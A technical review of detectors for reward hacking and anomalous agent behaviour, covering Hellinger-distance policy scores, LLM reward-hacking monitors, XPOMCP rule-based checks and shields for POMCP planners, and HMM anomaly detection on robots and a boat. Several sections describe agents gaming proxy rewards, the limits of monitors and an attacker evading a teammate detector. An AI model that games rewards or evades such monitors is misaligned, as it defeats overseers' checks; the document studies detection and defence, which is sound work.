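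Some of the better scores come from detectors that did little better than flagging every policy. The mean Hellinger detector scored 0.900 on the narrowing road, which corresponds to flagging all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones. Flagging everything would have added only one more false alarm. On the merging subtask with the scope error, its maximum of 0.818 corresponds to flagging all nine problematic policies and four of the seven acceptable ones.

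The range did much better in the epidemic, with a maximum F1 score of 0.923. At the threshold that gave this score, it caught all six problematic policies and flagged one acceptable one. That acceptable policy must have scored higher than five of the six problematic policies, because five of the 42 pairs were in the wrong order and no other acceptable policy can account for them. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging it would have missed those five.

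### Later tests in the same environments

The closest later result comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*. Their main aim was to prevent reward hacking during training by penalising departures from a trusted policy. They also checked how well the size of the departure predicted hacking, using the traffic and epidemic simulators and a third environment from Pan and colleagues, in which an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence between action distributions as the score, the AUROC was 98% in traffic, 82% in the epidemic and 79% for insulin. (Comparing the states that the policies visited gave 100%, 94% and 99%.)

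These figures are mostly higher than Polynomaly's, but they do not show that Kullback–Leibler is a better measure than Hellinger, because the two tests differed in almost everything else. For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the trusted policy to imitate a standard model of human driving, rather than using a small network. For the epidemic, they trained it to imitate a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that real governments had used. In these two environments and for insulin, the policies under test began training as copies of the trusted policy and had the same network design, so a large divergence reflected what training had changed. This avoids one of the main doubts about Polynomaly, where a large divergence could have come from a difference in network size.

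Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic policies also seem to have been unusually easy to separate. They trained the policies with penalties of many strengths on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The median true reward was about −46,000 or worse with the weaker penalties and −2,150 or better with the stronger ones, and no setting fell in between. The trusted policy's was −2,280. The penalty limited the same quantity that the detector would later measure, so policies trained this way will tend to split into a group that stayed close to the trusted policy and did well and a group that moved far away and did badly. Someone monitoring a policy from an unknown source can't count on such a gap.

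The definition of hacking differed too. Laidlaw and colleagues say that a policy trained on a proxy hacks its reward when its true reward is lower than the trusted policy's. Anyone can apply this rule without relying on one person's judgement, but it classifies even the borderline cases that Polynomaly left out as either hacking or not. In the epidemic, the trusted policy's true reward was −12.26. At the seven strongest penalties on action distributions, six of the medians were just below that, between −12.28 and −12.40, while policies with no penalty had a median of −29.57. Under the definition, all of these count as reward hacking. If a detector gave a low score to a policy at −12.28 because it barely differed from the trusted one, the rule would count that as an error, though most people would agree with the detector. This may partly explain why the epidemic score was lower than the traffic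 score.

Two years later, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reused the traffic, epidemic and insulin environments, again to study how to prevent reward hacking. It compares training methods by the true reward their policies earn, so it adds no new score for Polynomaly, which tests whether a detector can sort finished policies into good and bad.

### Detection without a trusted policy

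*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes a detector for agents that tamper with their own reward signal, which examines rewards instead of actions. The detector summarises the rewards in ten numbers, including their mean, their variance and the number of sudden jumps, and passes these to an isolation forest, the general-purpose anomaly detector that Mazzi and colleagues ran on Tiger. The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores in the training data. This method needs no trusted policy and no access to action probabilities. However, the car on the ramp gets its high reward without tampering, because traffic really does move faster, so the rewards themselves may not be unusual.

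For language models, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports that good and exploitative responses can both earn high rewards. Its detector instead uses the internal representations of the reward model, the network that scores the responses. It learns to recognise responses that score higher than a preferred answer for reasons that don't match the usual difference between good and bad answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) supports looking inside the networks, because a policy can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, while its overall Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model barely changes. The change is diluted, as it was in the mean in the epidemic example, but over many more possible outputs.

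*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when hacking began during training, which a single verdict on a finished policy cannot show. A detector called RHDA received the prompts, model outputs, scoring rubrics and, in some settings, proxy scores from six training runs, and had to identify the step where hacking started. Its estimates were closer to the reference step than those of the alternatives. Detectors built on Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, often detected hacking but placed its start too early, because of superficial cues, or too late, when the shortcut was already pervasive. Policy distances could in principle also locate the start of hacking, by treating an early checkpoint as the trusted policy and scoring each later checkpoint against it. The phase transitions that prompted Polynomaly would be a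 natural test of this approach.

Labels have also improved. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build known loopholes into an environment, so that a program can record with certainty whether an agent has used one. A version of Polynomaly built this way would not depend on one author's reading of the true reward, and it could include far more than 74 policies because nobody would have to label them by hand. But planted loopholes may be easier to find than those designers leave by accident, or different in kind.

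Better labels help to evaluate a detector, but they give it no more information when it is in use. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on monitors of a language model whose reward comes from an automatic checker. For a monitor that has the prompts, the responses, the checker's rewards and the changes to the policy, one can construct two cases with identical records where the model is hacking in only one. The cases differ only in which responses are truly correct. The monitor must respond identically to both, so its detection rate in the hacking case equals its false-alarm rate in the other.

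The argument also applies to Polynomaly, except that the designers' choice of trusted policy gives the detector some information about their goals. It has no other source of this information, because the squared Hellinger distance depends only on the two policies and the states reached. If the designers had approved a policy that stops on the ramp, the same calculation would have given the high scores to the cars that merge.

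## Can it flag a single unexpected decision?

It can, if the agent plans by simulation and an expert can describe sensible behaviour well enough. Pan and colleagues' detector gave one verdict per policy, while XPOMCP, the method of Mazzi and colleagues, gives one per decision. Nearly all of XPOMCP's verdicts on the Tiger problem were correct, but most of that success seems to come from the expert's rule rather than the Hellinger distance. XPOMCP also uses the distance differently, applying it to the agent's beliefs about its surroundings instead of the probabilities of its actions.

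### A planner with no written policy

David Silver and Joel Veness introduced the planner, POMCP, in 2010, and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted. POMCP stores its belief as a large set of *particles*, each a guess at the hidden state. If 850 of 1,000 particles place the tiger on the left, the belief that it is there is 0.85. To choose an action, the planner draws a particle, assumes it is the true state, simulates a sequence of actions and observations, and records the total reward. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the action with the highest average reward. Because it does this only for beliefs it reaches, it never has a complete policy.

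The planner splits its simulations between actions that have done well so far and actions it has hardly tried. It adds a bonus of c√(log N / n) to each action's average reward, where N is the number of simulations from the current situation and n is the number that tried this action, and simulates the action with the highest total. The constant *c* should equal the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, which is 110 in Tiger. After 100 simulations, an action tried ten times then gets a bonus of about 75. If *c* is 40, the bonus is only about 27, and the planner may never return to a good action that does badly in its first few simulations.

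Designers have to choose *c* by hand, and setting it too low causes occasional bad decisions with no obvious pattern. Mazzi and colleagues therefore set it too low on purpose to test their detector.

### From a rule to a score

The expert's rule for Tiger leaves two thresholds, *x* and *y*, to be filled in. The agent should listen while its confidence about the tiger's position is at most *x*, and open a door when its confidence that the treasure is behind it is at least *y*. The expert also requires both doors to use the same values and *y* to be above 0.9.

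To fill in the blanks, the solver turns each logged decision into a constraint. If the agent opened a door, its belief must meet the condition for opening, and if it did something else, its belief must not. Usually no values satisfy every constraint, so the solver finds the values that break the fewest. It may not break the expert's own requirements. If several solutions tie, it picks the one closest to the logged beliefs.

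Some decisions that break the finished rule are mistakes, while others break it only because the rule is approximate. XPOMCP separates them by the Hellinger distance H between the belief behind each decision and the nearest sampled belief that satisfies the rule. An H near 0 suggests a borderline case, and a higher H suggests that the rule's imprecision doesn't explain the decision. The experiments in *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, 2022) used 1,000 samples.

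### Results on Tiger

In Tiger, the agent gains 10 points for opening the door to the treasure, loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger and loses 1 each time it listens. Opening a door with confidence *p* that it hides the treasure therefore gains 110*p* − 100 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above about 0.91. One sound gives a confidence of 0.85, at which opening loses 6.5 points on average, and two sounds from the same side raise it to 0.97, at which opening gains 6.7. Confidence depends only on how many more sounds came from one side than from the other, so beliefs cluster near 0.5, 0.85, 0.97 and a few higher values, with small variations because the planner uses a finite number of particles.

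Mazzi and colleagues describe one log in detail, from a planner with *c* set to 40. The solver's rule was to listen up to a confidence of 0.847 and open a door from 0.966. There is a gap because the log has no beliefs in between. Of the 2,659 decisions, 1,058 broke the rule, and their scores fell into three groups, near 0, around 0.15 and around 0.4. A direct calculation gives almost the same levels. For an agent that opened a door at a confidence of 0.86, the nearest acceptable belief is 0.966, so

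H = √(1 − √(0.86 × 0.966) − √(0.14 × 0.034)) = 0.14

The Hellinger distance H is 0.42 for an agent that opened a door at a confidence of 0.5, with no idea where the tiger was. H is near 0 for some decisions, such as listening at a confidence of 0.8471 when the limit was 0.8470. With a threshold of 0.045, XPOMCP flagged all 637 wrong decisions and no correct ones.

Tiger is small enough for another algorithm to compute the best policy exactly, so Mazzi and colleagues could check every verdict. They generated 50 logs of 1,000 runs for each of three faulty settings of *c* and compared XPOMCP with isolation forest. The table includes *average precision*, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of decisions that are wrong.

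| | *c* = 85 | *c* = 65 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 0.04% | 2.03% | 23.74% |
| AUROC, XPOMCP | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| AUROC, isolation forest | 0.964 | 0.992 | 0.675 |
| Average precision, XPOMCP | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Average precision, isolation forest | 0.057 | 0.539 | 0.333 |
| Best F1 score, XPOMCP | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Best F1 score, isolation forest | 0.020 | 0.771 | 0.437 |

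At *c* = 85, the two methods have similar AUROCs, but isolation forest raises many false alarms, so its average precision is very low. A run has at most ten steps, so a log of 1,000 runs contains at most about four wrong decisions on average. XPOMCP found nearly all of these with few false alarms.

Isolation forest has a different problem at *c* = 40. It relies on anomalies being rare, but almost a quarter of the decisions were wrong. Its average precision was 0.333, not far above the 0.237 expected from random scores. Mazzi and colleagues' headline claim of an AUROC improvement of up to 47% comes from this setting (0.995 is 47% more than 0.675), the one least suited to isolation forest.

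### How much of this is the expert's rule?

By a rough estimate from the detailed log, a detector that flagged every decision that broke the rule, without measuring distance, would have caught all 637 errors but also flagged 421 borderline cases. Its precision would have been 60% and its F1 score 0.75, which is higher than the 0.59 that isolation forest scored on the same log. Adding the distance removed the 421 false alarms and raised the F1 score to 1.

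Even that overstates what the distance contributes. The expert required *y* to exceed 0.9, which lies in the gap between the clusters at 0.85 and 0.97, so a one-line check for doors opened at a confidence below 0.9 would probably have given nearly the same verdicts without a solver or a distance. These results also don't favour the Hellinger distance over other measures. With only two hidden states, the distance from the rule increases as confidence falls below 0.966, so subtracting the confidence from 0.966 would rank the wrongly opened doors in the same order.

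Isolation forest received the same beliefs and actions but no rule, so the comparison mainly measures the value of expert knowledge. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) present it in much the same way in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, stating that their goal is to show that XPOMCP can use prior knowledge and that it outperforms isolation forest because of this knowledge.

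The expert's minimum also protects the rule from the planner's own mistakes. Mazzi gives an example without a minimum in rocksample, a problem where a robot crosses a board with 11 rocks and tries to collect only the valuable ones. The rule was to collect a rock when the confidence that it is valuable is at least *u*, which the solver fits to the planner's behaviour. For a planner with 262,144 particles, the solver set *u* to 0.835, and the robot never collected a rock below that level. For a planner with only 2,048 particles, it set *u* to 0.627, and the robot still collected 70 rocks below that level. Collecting a rock at a confidence of 0.7 would therefore break the rule fitted to the good planner but not the one fitted to the poor planner.

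If the expert gets the rule badly wrong, the effect is easier to notice. Mazzi gives the example of a rule that has a robot move fast when its path is probably cluttered instead of clear. XPOMCP would then flag many sensible decisions, such as moving fast with no expectation of clutter, and the expert would see that the rule was at fault.

### A robot that chooses its speed

The robot with three speeds is a harder test. Its path has eight segments with three possible levels of obstruction each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible hidden states. The robot's sensor reports obstacles 79% of the time on lightly obstructed segments and 86% on heavily obstructed ones, so it takes many readings to tell them apart. Mazzi and colleagues set *c* to 90 instead of the correct 103 and logged 100 runs. The solver produced this rule:

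- go fast if the segment is clear with a probability of at least 0.910,
- or heavily obstructed with a probability of at most 0.013,
- or clear with a probability of at least 0.838 and lightly obstructed with a probability of at least 0.132.

Only 33 of the 3,500 decisions broke the rule, including the four that scored above the threshold of 0.1. In two of the four, the robot went fast with almost no idea how obstructed the segment was. In the other two, it put the probability that the segment was clear at only about 0.67.

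The remaining 29 decisions scored between 0.0105 and 0.0411, well below the lowest flagged score of 0.1389. In the one closest to the rule, the belief was 0.826 clear, 0.160 lightly obstructed and 0.014 heavily obstructed, which missed the limit for heavy obstruction by 0.001. Cases like this are expected because the rule depends only on the current segment, while the planner also uses the segment's length and the rest of the path. On a modified map, Mazzi found that the robot kept slowing down on one very short stretch even when it was nearly certain the way was clear. The stretch was too short for speed to bring much benefit, so he excluded it from the rule.

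The verdicts depend on which log the solver uses. Mazzi and colleagues also fitted the same rule template to a smaller log of 350 decisions, and the minimum probability of "clear" in the last condition was 0.714 instead of 0.838. One fast move, with a belief of 0.678 clear, 0.228 lightly obstructed and 0.094 heavily obstructed, appears in both analyses. Its score is 0.1389 under the rule from the larger log and 0.0291 under the rule from the smaller one, so XPOMCP flags it only under the first rule.

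The score can also miss excessive caution. A robot that moves slowly along a segment it knows to be clear breaks the rule, because its belief meets the condition for going fast. But the score is the distance from the robot's belief to beliefs that meet that condition, so it is close to 0. As Mazzi and colleagues describe the procedure, it can therefore flag a robot that goes fast when it shouldn't, but not one that fails to go fast when it should. This matters less in Tiger because every action has its own condition.

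Nobody knows how many of the four flags were right or how many errors XPOMCP missed. Mazzi and colleagues could not compute an exact policy for a problem of this size, so they inspected the flagged decisions by hand and reported no precision or recall.

A rough check using the published figures suggests, oddly, that going fast is never worthwhile, even when the rule allows it. A collision loses 100 points, and at top speed its probability is 2.8% even on a clear segment, so the average loss is 2.8 points. Medium speed is safe on a clear segment, and going fast earns only as many extra points as the segment's length, which is never more than 1.4. Going fast is an even worse choice on obstructed segments. The robot's speed doesn't affect what it encounters or observes later, so no long-term benefit makes up for the loss. Either the simulator used different numbers or the planner was making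 a systematic mistake, which the solver then recorded as normal behaviour.

### Blocking actions during operation

XPOMCP examines decisions after the fact. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* uses the same rules to stop bad decisions before they happen. Before each search, a *shield* permits an action only if it has no rule, if the current belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is within H = 0.10 of at least one of 1,000 sampled beliefs that satisfy it. The planner then chooses among the permitted actions as usual. If there are none, the shield uses a safe default, which in Tiger is to listen.

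The Hellinger distance softens the rule by separating small violations from large ones. Suppose a rule allows a robot to go fast only when the risk of a collision is below 5%. A strict shield would block high speed at a risk of 40% and also at 5.2%. The robot should clearly slow down at 40%, but at 5.2% it may have a good reason to go fast that the rule leaves out.

A tolerance of 0.10 is looser than it seems. It lowers the confidence a rule requires to open a door from 0.966 to about 0.90, and it raises the robot's limit on the probability of heavy obstruction from 0.013 to about 0.064, nearly five times as high.

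The experiments compared each planner's average return with and without the shield. Return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. For every planner, including the faulty ones, the shield used a rule fitted to a log from that same planner.

| | *c* | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 1,000 runs | 110 (correct) | 3.702 | 3.702 | 0 |
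| | 80 | 3.593 | 3.702 | 4 |
| | 60 | 3.088 | 3.702 | 121 |
| | 40 | −4.173 | 3.702 | 647 |
| Robot speed, 100 runs | 103 (correct) | 24.716 | 26.045 | 7 |
| | 90 | 18.030 | 22.680 | 12 |
| | 70 | 4.943 | 8.970 | 51 |
| | 50 | 0.692 | 1.638 | 171 |

In Tiger, the shield corrected all of the planner's mistakes at every faulty setting. This was possible because the rule covers every action and can reproduce the best policy exactly. The robot's rule covers only the top speed, so the shield could not prevent the many mistakes the planner also made at low and medium speeds when *c* = 50. The improvement at that setting was the only one in the table that was not statistically significant.

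Some of the robot's gains are too large for the blocked moves to explain. At *c* = 90, the return rose by 4.65 per run, or 465 points over 100 runs, but the shield changed only 12 decisions. Even on a heavily obstructed segment, a fast move has a 25% chance of a collision, so blocking one adds at most 25 points to the return on average, or 300 for all 12. The rest must be due to luck or indirect effects. For example, the planner no longer uses simulations on blocked actions, so it may choose better among the others.

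It is also unclear whether softening the rule helped, because the experiments did not include a shield without the Hellinger distance. Tiger could not have shown a difference, because the tolerance lowers the limit for opening a door to about 0.90, which is still above the cluster at 0.85, and a strict shield that ruled out every action would have defaulted to listening anyway. For the robot, a strict shield would have blocked more fast moves, which would have increased the return, according to the published figures.

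Mazzi's rocksample results suggest that shields could be useful on machines with little computing power. With 4,096 particles, a shield raised the planner's return from 10.21 to 11.98. Doubling the particles without a shield gave a slightly higher return of 12.32, but took 8.05 seconds, compared with 4.64 for the shielded planner.

### Later work

Mazzi's thesis also addresses the method's dependence on which beliefs happen to be in the log. A version called Active XPOMCP computes two rules that fit the log equally well, one as strict as possible and one as loose as possible. It then gives the planner simulated observations that lead to beliefs between the two, records the planner's actions, and repeats the process until the rules nearly agree. In rocksample, this took no more than 20 runs. The result describes the planner's usual behavior more accurately, but doesn't show whether that behavior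 is good.

The 2023 paper on risk-aware shielding lets an expert set an explicit limit on risk, such as a collision risk of at most 5%. The shield uses the planner's own simulator to calculate that risk for the current belief. This addresses a weakness of the Hellinger distance, which measures how far a belief is from the rule but not how much harm the action is likely to cause.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) computes shields from a formal requirement instead of fitted rules. The agent must reach its goal with probability one and enter an unsafe state with probability zero. This provides a guarantee that XPOMCP cannot, but the requirement would be too strict for the robot with three speeds. As long as the robot cannot rule out an obstruction, both medium and high speed carry some risk of collision, so it would have to go slowly everywhere.

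*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) uses logs of beliefs and actions to learn logical rules for actions that the agent should continue over several steps. The rules are similar to XPOMCP's, but they guide the planner's simulations towards promising choices instead of identifying bad decisions.

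## What can be compared when the agent's policy cannot be read?

An operator can compare the agent's actions with a prediction of them, or its recent behaviour with a record of normal runs. Pan and colleagues' detector needed the probabilities inside two policies, and XPOMCP needed the planner's beliefs, but someone monitoring a robot from outside may have neither. For a single action, the Hellinger distance gives no more information than the action's predicted probability. It becomes more useful when there are enough observations to estimate a distribution.

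### One action at a time

Suppose an observer predicts that a robot will turn left with a probability of 0.6, go straight with 0.3 and turn right with 0.1, and the robot turns right. The observed distribution gives "right" a probability of 1 and the other actions 0, so only one term remains in the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ). If *q* is the predicted probability of the action that the agent took,

H² = 1 − √q

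For the right turn, this is 1 − √0.1 = 0.684. The score depends only on *q* and rises as *q* falls, so ranking single actions by score is the same as ranking them from least to most probable under the prediction. An alarm for every H² above 0.9 is therefore the same as an alarm for every action with a predicted probability below 1%.

The score is also high when an agent is supposed to act randomly. If it should choose evenly among four actions, *q* is 0.25 whichever it picks, and H² is 0.5 at every step. With ten equally likely actions, H² is 0.684, the same as for the surprising right turn. A fixed threshold would therefore raise more alarms in situations that offer more reasonable choices.

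One remedy is to subtract the average score of a healthy agent, which is 1 − Σ qᵢ√qᵢ. For the robot this average is 0.339, so the corrected scores are −0.114 for left, 0.113 for straight and 0.345 for right. With four equally likely actions, every corrected score is 0.

A broken agent that always picks the same one of four actions predicted to be equally likely would still get a corrected score of 0 at every step. To notice the fault, the observer has to count the agent's actions over repeated visits to the same state. Over 50 visits, a healthy agent's action frequencies would differ from the prediction by an average H² of about 0.0075, while the broken agent's would differ by an H² of 0.5.

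### Predicting a team-mate's actions

Kazari and colleagues studied teams of agents that share a reward. An attacker takes over one agent, either by choosing its actions or by distorting its observations. Its teammates see only its actions, so they can't tell which method the attacker used.

Each agent needs a separate prediction network for each of its team-mates, so a team of ten needs 90 networks. The networks train on 20,000 episodes, or complete runs of the task, after the team has finished training. The score is the logarithm of the chosen action's predicted probability divided by that of the most likely action, so if an agent has four equally likely actions, each scores 0.

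This only partly corrects for randomness. A healthy agent that follows the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores −0.39 on average, while one that is fully predictable or chooses evenly scores 0. The threshold has to allow for this difference. Subtracting the expected score, as in the Hellinger example, would remove it.

Kazari and colleagues ran 400 episodes of each attack and averaged the score from the start of the episode. An alarm from any team-mate counted as a detection. The AUROCs were high:

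| Task | Agents in team | Attack on actions | Attack on observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II battle, "2s3z" | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II battle, "MMM" | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Hunting a prey | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Collecting food on a grid | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the ten-agent battle, which lasts up to 150 steps, the team detected both attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. The units have more than ten possible actions, some of which get very low probabilities from the networks, and an attacker tends to pick one of those. The hunters have only five actions, which are almost equally likely in the first few steps, so detecting an attack on them took a larger share of the 25-step episode.

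An attacker who knows the detector can usually avoid it only by doing less damage. In the food-collecting task, however, one such attacker did full damage and set off alarms in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the method can fail when teammates' views of their surroundings overlap too little for them to predict each other, or when the task needs such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

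The Hellinger distance would probably be less sensitive than this score to a nearly impossible action. Suppose a healthy agent follows the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for 20 steps, except for one action with a predicted probability of one in 10,000. That action lowers the average log score by 0.42, more than three times the score's usual standard deviation. It raises the average H² by only 0.03, about one standard deviation, because no single step can score above 1. But this limit also reduces false alarms when a network wrongly assigns a normal action a near-zero probability.

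OIL-AD uses the same log ratio. Wang and colleagues train a network that gives each action a value and a probability proportional to the exponential of that value. The difference between the values of the chosen action and the best action therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

OIL-AD also checks whether the agent's position improves over time, which can reveal faults that single actions do not show. A taxi driver who takes a detour to increase the fare might make a plausible turn at every junction and still get no closer to the destination. Wang and colleagues report that OIL-AD improves F1 score by about 14% on average over existing methods.

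### Sensor readings instead of actions

When an observer can't identify separate actions, it can compare sensor readings instead. In *Dynamic Bayesian Approach for decision-making in Ego-Things*, a small autonomous vehicle drove laps around a rectangle, and a model learned to predict its steering angle, rotor velocity and power. During the test, the vehicle met an obstacle, made a U-turn and drove back the other way. The U-turn and the curves in the new direction counted as abnormal. The score at each moment was the unsquared distance H.

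The AUROC was 60.4% with power alone, 78.2% with steering and power, and 73.0% with all three signals, so adding a signal can make detection worse. The researchers chose the best combination using the test run's labels, so the 78.2% is probably an overestimate.

A single reading has much the same limitation as a single action. If the prediction and the sensor noise have constant spreads, the distance depends only on the gap between the predicted and measured values. Detecting that the steering has become less steady, for example, takes several readings.

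### Sorting behaviour into modes

A window of readings provides a distribution, but the window may mix different situations. A boat has different normal headings on its way out and on its way back, and a single average over both would describe neither trip. Azzalini and colleagues therefore use a hidden Markov model and measure H² only within the most common mode of the last 50 readings.

The model has a bell curve for each mode's readings and a set of probabilities for which mode comes next. The number of modes is set using a statistical criterion that rewards a closer fit and penalizes extra parameters. During operation, the detector finds the most likely sequence of modes for the current window of readings, keeps only the readings from the most common mode, and fits a new bell curve to them. It compares this curve with the model's curve for normal behavior in that mode, then moves the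 window forward by one reading and repeats.

Suppose a boat heading north normally averages 1.0 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 (the figures are invented). Of the last 50 readings, 35 belong to the northbound mode, and their average speed is 1.2 with the same spread. The shift is two standard deviations, so H² is 0.393. The other 15 readings don't affect the score. A fault that occurs only in a brief mode could go unnoticed, because that mode may never be the most common one in a window.

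The formula for bell curves in the 2020 paper contains a misprint. It multiplies the sum of the means by their difference instead of squaring the difference. For two curves with means of 0.5 and 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.2, the printed formula can give an H² of −4.75 instead of 0.393.

### One anomalous day on the lake

The boat on Lake Garda made 11 runs along the same planned route. These produced 76,213 readings, or about 21 hours' worth, of its heading, speed, acceleration, position and the power to its two propellers. The model learned from the day 1 data. An expert judged days 2 to 10 normal and day 11 anomalous, because on day 11 the boat drifted off course on the legs that run down the map. It also went much too fast on the first leg up the map, but a map of the route doesn't show speed.

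Azzalini and colleagues compared their score, H², with the usual alternative, the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the readings are under the normal model. On day 2, H² stayed very low, while the negative log-likelihood rose to about 1,000 on downward legs that looked normal. Because the negative log-likelihood has no maximum, an operator could hardly have known in advance whether 1,000 was worrying. On day 11, H² rose when the boat left its course and fell when it returned, but the negative log-likelihood stayed high. The area under the ROC curve for that day was 6% higher with the Hellinger distance than with the negative log-likelihood.

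That result shows that the detector can follow this fault on this boat. It is weak evidence about other faults, and even the 6% is uncertain. *Detecting Anomalies in the Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (Azzalini, 2022) reports that the anomalous run has 6,620 readings, 2,837 of them labelled anomalous, but consecutive windows share 49 of their 50 readings. Only about 130 windows fit into the run without overlapping, and the anomalous ones come from a few stretches of bad behaviour. One leg on which the likelihood performed badly could account for much of the difference.

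The choice of window length adds to the doubt. Azzalini and colleagues chose 50 readings after some tests, but don't say which days they used. If the tests included day 11, the detector had an advantage it would not have with a new fault.

### Choosing the window length

A long window dilutes a short fault. Suppose one sensor's readings jump by three standard deviations for ten seconds. At one reading per second, a ten-reading window that covers exactly this period gives an H² of 0.675. A window of 50 readings gives 0.072 and a window of 100 gives 0.029, because most of the readings in these longer windows are normal.

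But a short window is noisy. If a boat has seven sensors with independent readings and nothing has changed, H² will still average about 0.2 in a window of ten, because ten readings are too few to estimate the means and spreads precisely. In a window of 50 the average is about 0.04. A lasting shift of half a standard deviation in one sensor adds roughly 0.03, so it would be very hard to see in the shorter window. Real readings taken a second apart tend to resemble each other, so the actual noise is probably larger.

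If the detector tracks how the seven sensors vary together, it also needs at least eight readings. With fewer, the estimated bell curve has zero width in at least one direction, and H² is 1 whatever the robot does.

Both short and long windows can delay detection. In the ten-agent StarCraft battle, Kazari and colleagues found that short windows needed a more lenient threshold to keep false alarms at 1% of episodes, so the alarm came later. With long windows, when an attack on the agent's actions began partway through an episode, the average still included the normal steps before it, so the score took longer to fall.

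### Comparing whole runs

After a run, the operator can fit a second hidden Markov model to it and compare the two models using the distance that combines readings and transitions. Azzalini and colleagues pair the most similar modes and weight each pair's distance by the share of time the robot normally spends in that mode. Each weighted distance is that mode's contribution to the total.

| Mode | Day 2 (normal) | Day 11 (anomalous) |
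|---|---|---|
| Up the map | 0.0048 | 0.0063 |
| Down the map | 0.0052 | 0.2103 |
| To the right | 0.0012 | 0.0258 |
| Total | 0.0112 | 0.2424 |

The total for day 11 is more than 20 times the total for day 2 and far above the limit of three standard deviations that Azzalini and colleagues suggest. A total near 1 was unlikely, because a robot that divides its time equally among three modes and behaves completely differently in only one has a total of about 1/3.

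The downward mode contributed 87% of the total on day 11. Within that mode, the boat had a lower average speed, a more variable heading and a higher probability of staying in the mode from one second to the next. These changes suggest that it was moving slowly and failing to hold a straight line. An engineer would know where to look but not the cause, because a current, a damaged propeller or a software fault could all have this effect.

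Comparing whole runs can hide a brief anomaly. The upward mode's distance on day 11 was close to that on day 2, even though the boat had gone much too fast on the first upward leg. The boat normally covers the area in six cycles up and down, so one fast leg has little effect on a model of the whole run. The sliding window did detect the anomaly.

The home robot made 149 runs over nine days to simulate a month of normal use. The method learned from a single normal run for each of the three rooms the robot visited. It found all four labelled anomalies and gave low distances to the other runs. This is better evidence than one day on the lake, but four anomalies is a small sample. A method that caught only half of all anomalies would find all four about 6% of the time.

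Azzalini and colleagues did not compare this result with the likelihood, because the likelihood of a run depends on its length and the runs had different lengths. Dividing each run's likelihood by its number of readings would have largely solved this problem and allowed a comparison with the Hellinger distance. They also could not test the sliding window on this robot, because the expert had labelled whole runs and not the moments when something went wrong.

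### Learning from less data

One normal run is enough only if it includes everything the robot normally does. A full cycle of the boat's task takes about 950 seconds, so 250 seconds of training data omits some of the boat's ordinary behaviour, and the model will raise false alarms when that behaviour occurs. In *Adversarial Data Augmentation for HMM-based Anomaly Detection*, Castellini, Masillo and colleagues try to reduce such alarms by adding artificial examples of normal behaviour.

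Their program takes each normal window and changes every reading by at most 0.05 standard deviations, in the direction that increases H² fastest. If the detector flags the changed window, the program adds it to the training data as a normal example, on the assumption that such a small change can't make normal behaviour anomalous. It then retrains the model and raises the threshold if any of the original windows now scores above it. It does all of this three times.

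Castellini and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical plant, a small water treatment plant, an unmanned aircraft and the Lake Garda boat. They report F1 scores with normal windows as the positive class, the reverse of the usual convention. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore score quite well, as the last row of the table shows. The other rows give average scores before and after the program added its examples, including Azzalini's detailed results for the aircraft and boat.

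| Training readings | Chemical plant | Aircraft | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.151 → 0.452 | 0.049 → 0.207 | 0.025 → 0.129 |
| 500 | 0.554 → 0.844 | 0.300 → 0.613 | 0.261 → 0.512 |
| 1,000 | 0.842 → 0.957 | 0.804 → 0.886 | 0.822 → 0.822 |
| 1,500 | 0.955 → 0.990 | 0.847 → 0.909 | 0.845 → 0.827 |
| Never raising an alarm | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.727 |

With 250 readings, the detector was practically useless. A score of 0.151 on the chemical plant corresponds to accepting only about a tenth of the normal windows as normal. The added examples helped most when data were scarce, and on the boat they helped only until the training data covered a full cycle. At the water treatment plant, 5,000 readings with added examples gave a better score than 20,000 without them. Random noise and other standard ways of creating extra data did not consistently improve detection.

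On the chemical plant, with 500 readings, the program added only about six windows on average, yet the score rose from 0.554 to 0.844. Some of this improvement may be due to the higher threshold and not to the added windows.

A higher threshold also risks missing real faults, and F1 scores of this kind can hide those misses. The score of 0.990 on the chemical plant means the detector missed at most about 6% of the anomalous windows. But a detector could score 0.909 on the aircraft while missing about 40% of them, or 0.845 on the boat while missing almost half.

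### Comparison with other detectors

Azzalini later compared the hidden Markov model detector with five others on 340 simulated boat runs, 463 runs by an office patrol robot, and 238 runs by a home robot, 12 of them anomalous. He used the detector without the added examples because he considered their benefit negligible when all the robot data were available. That fits the results for the boat, but the added examples still produced a gain of 0.061 for the aircraft with the largest training set.

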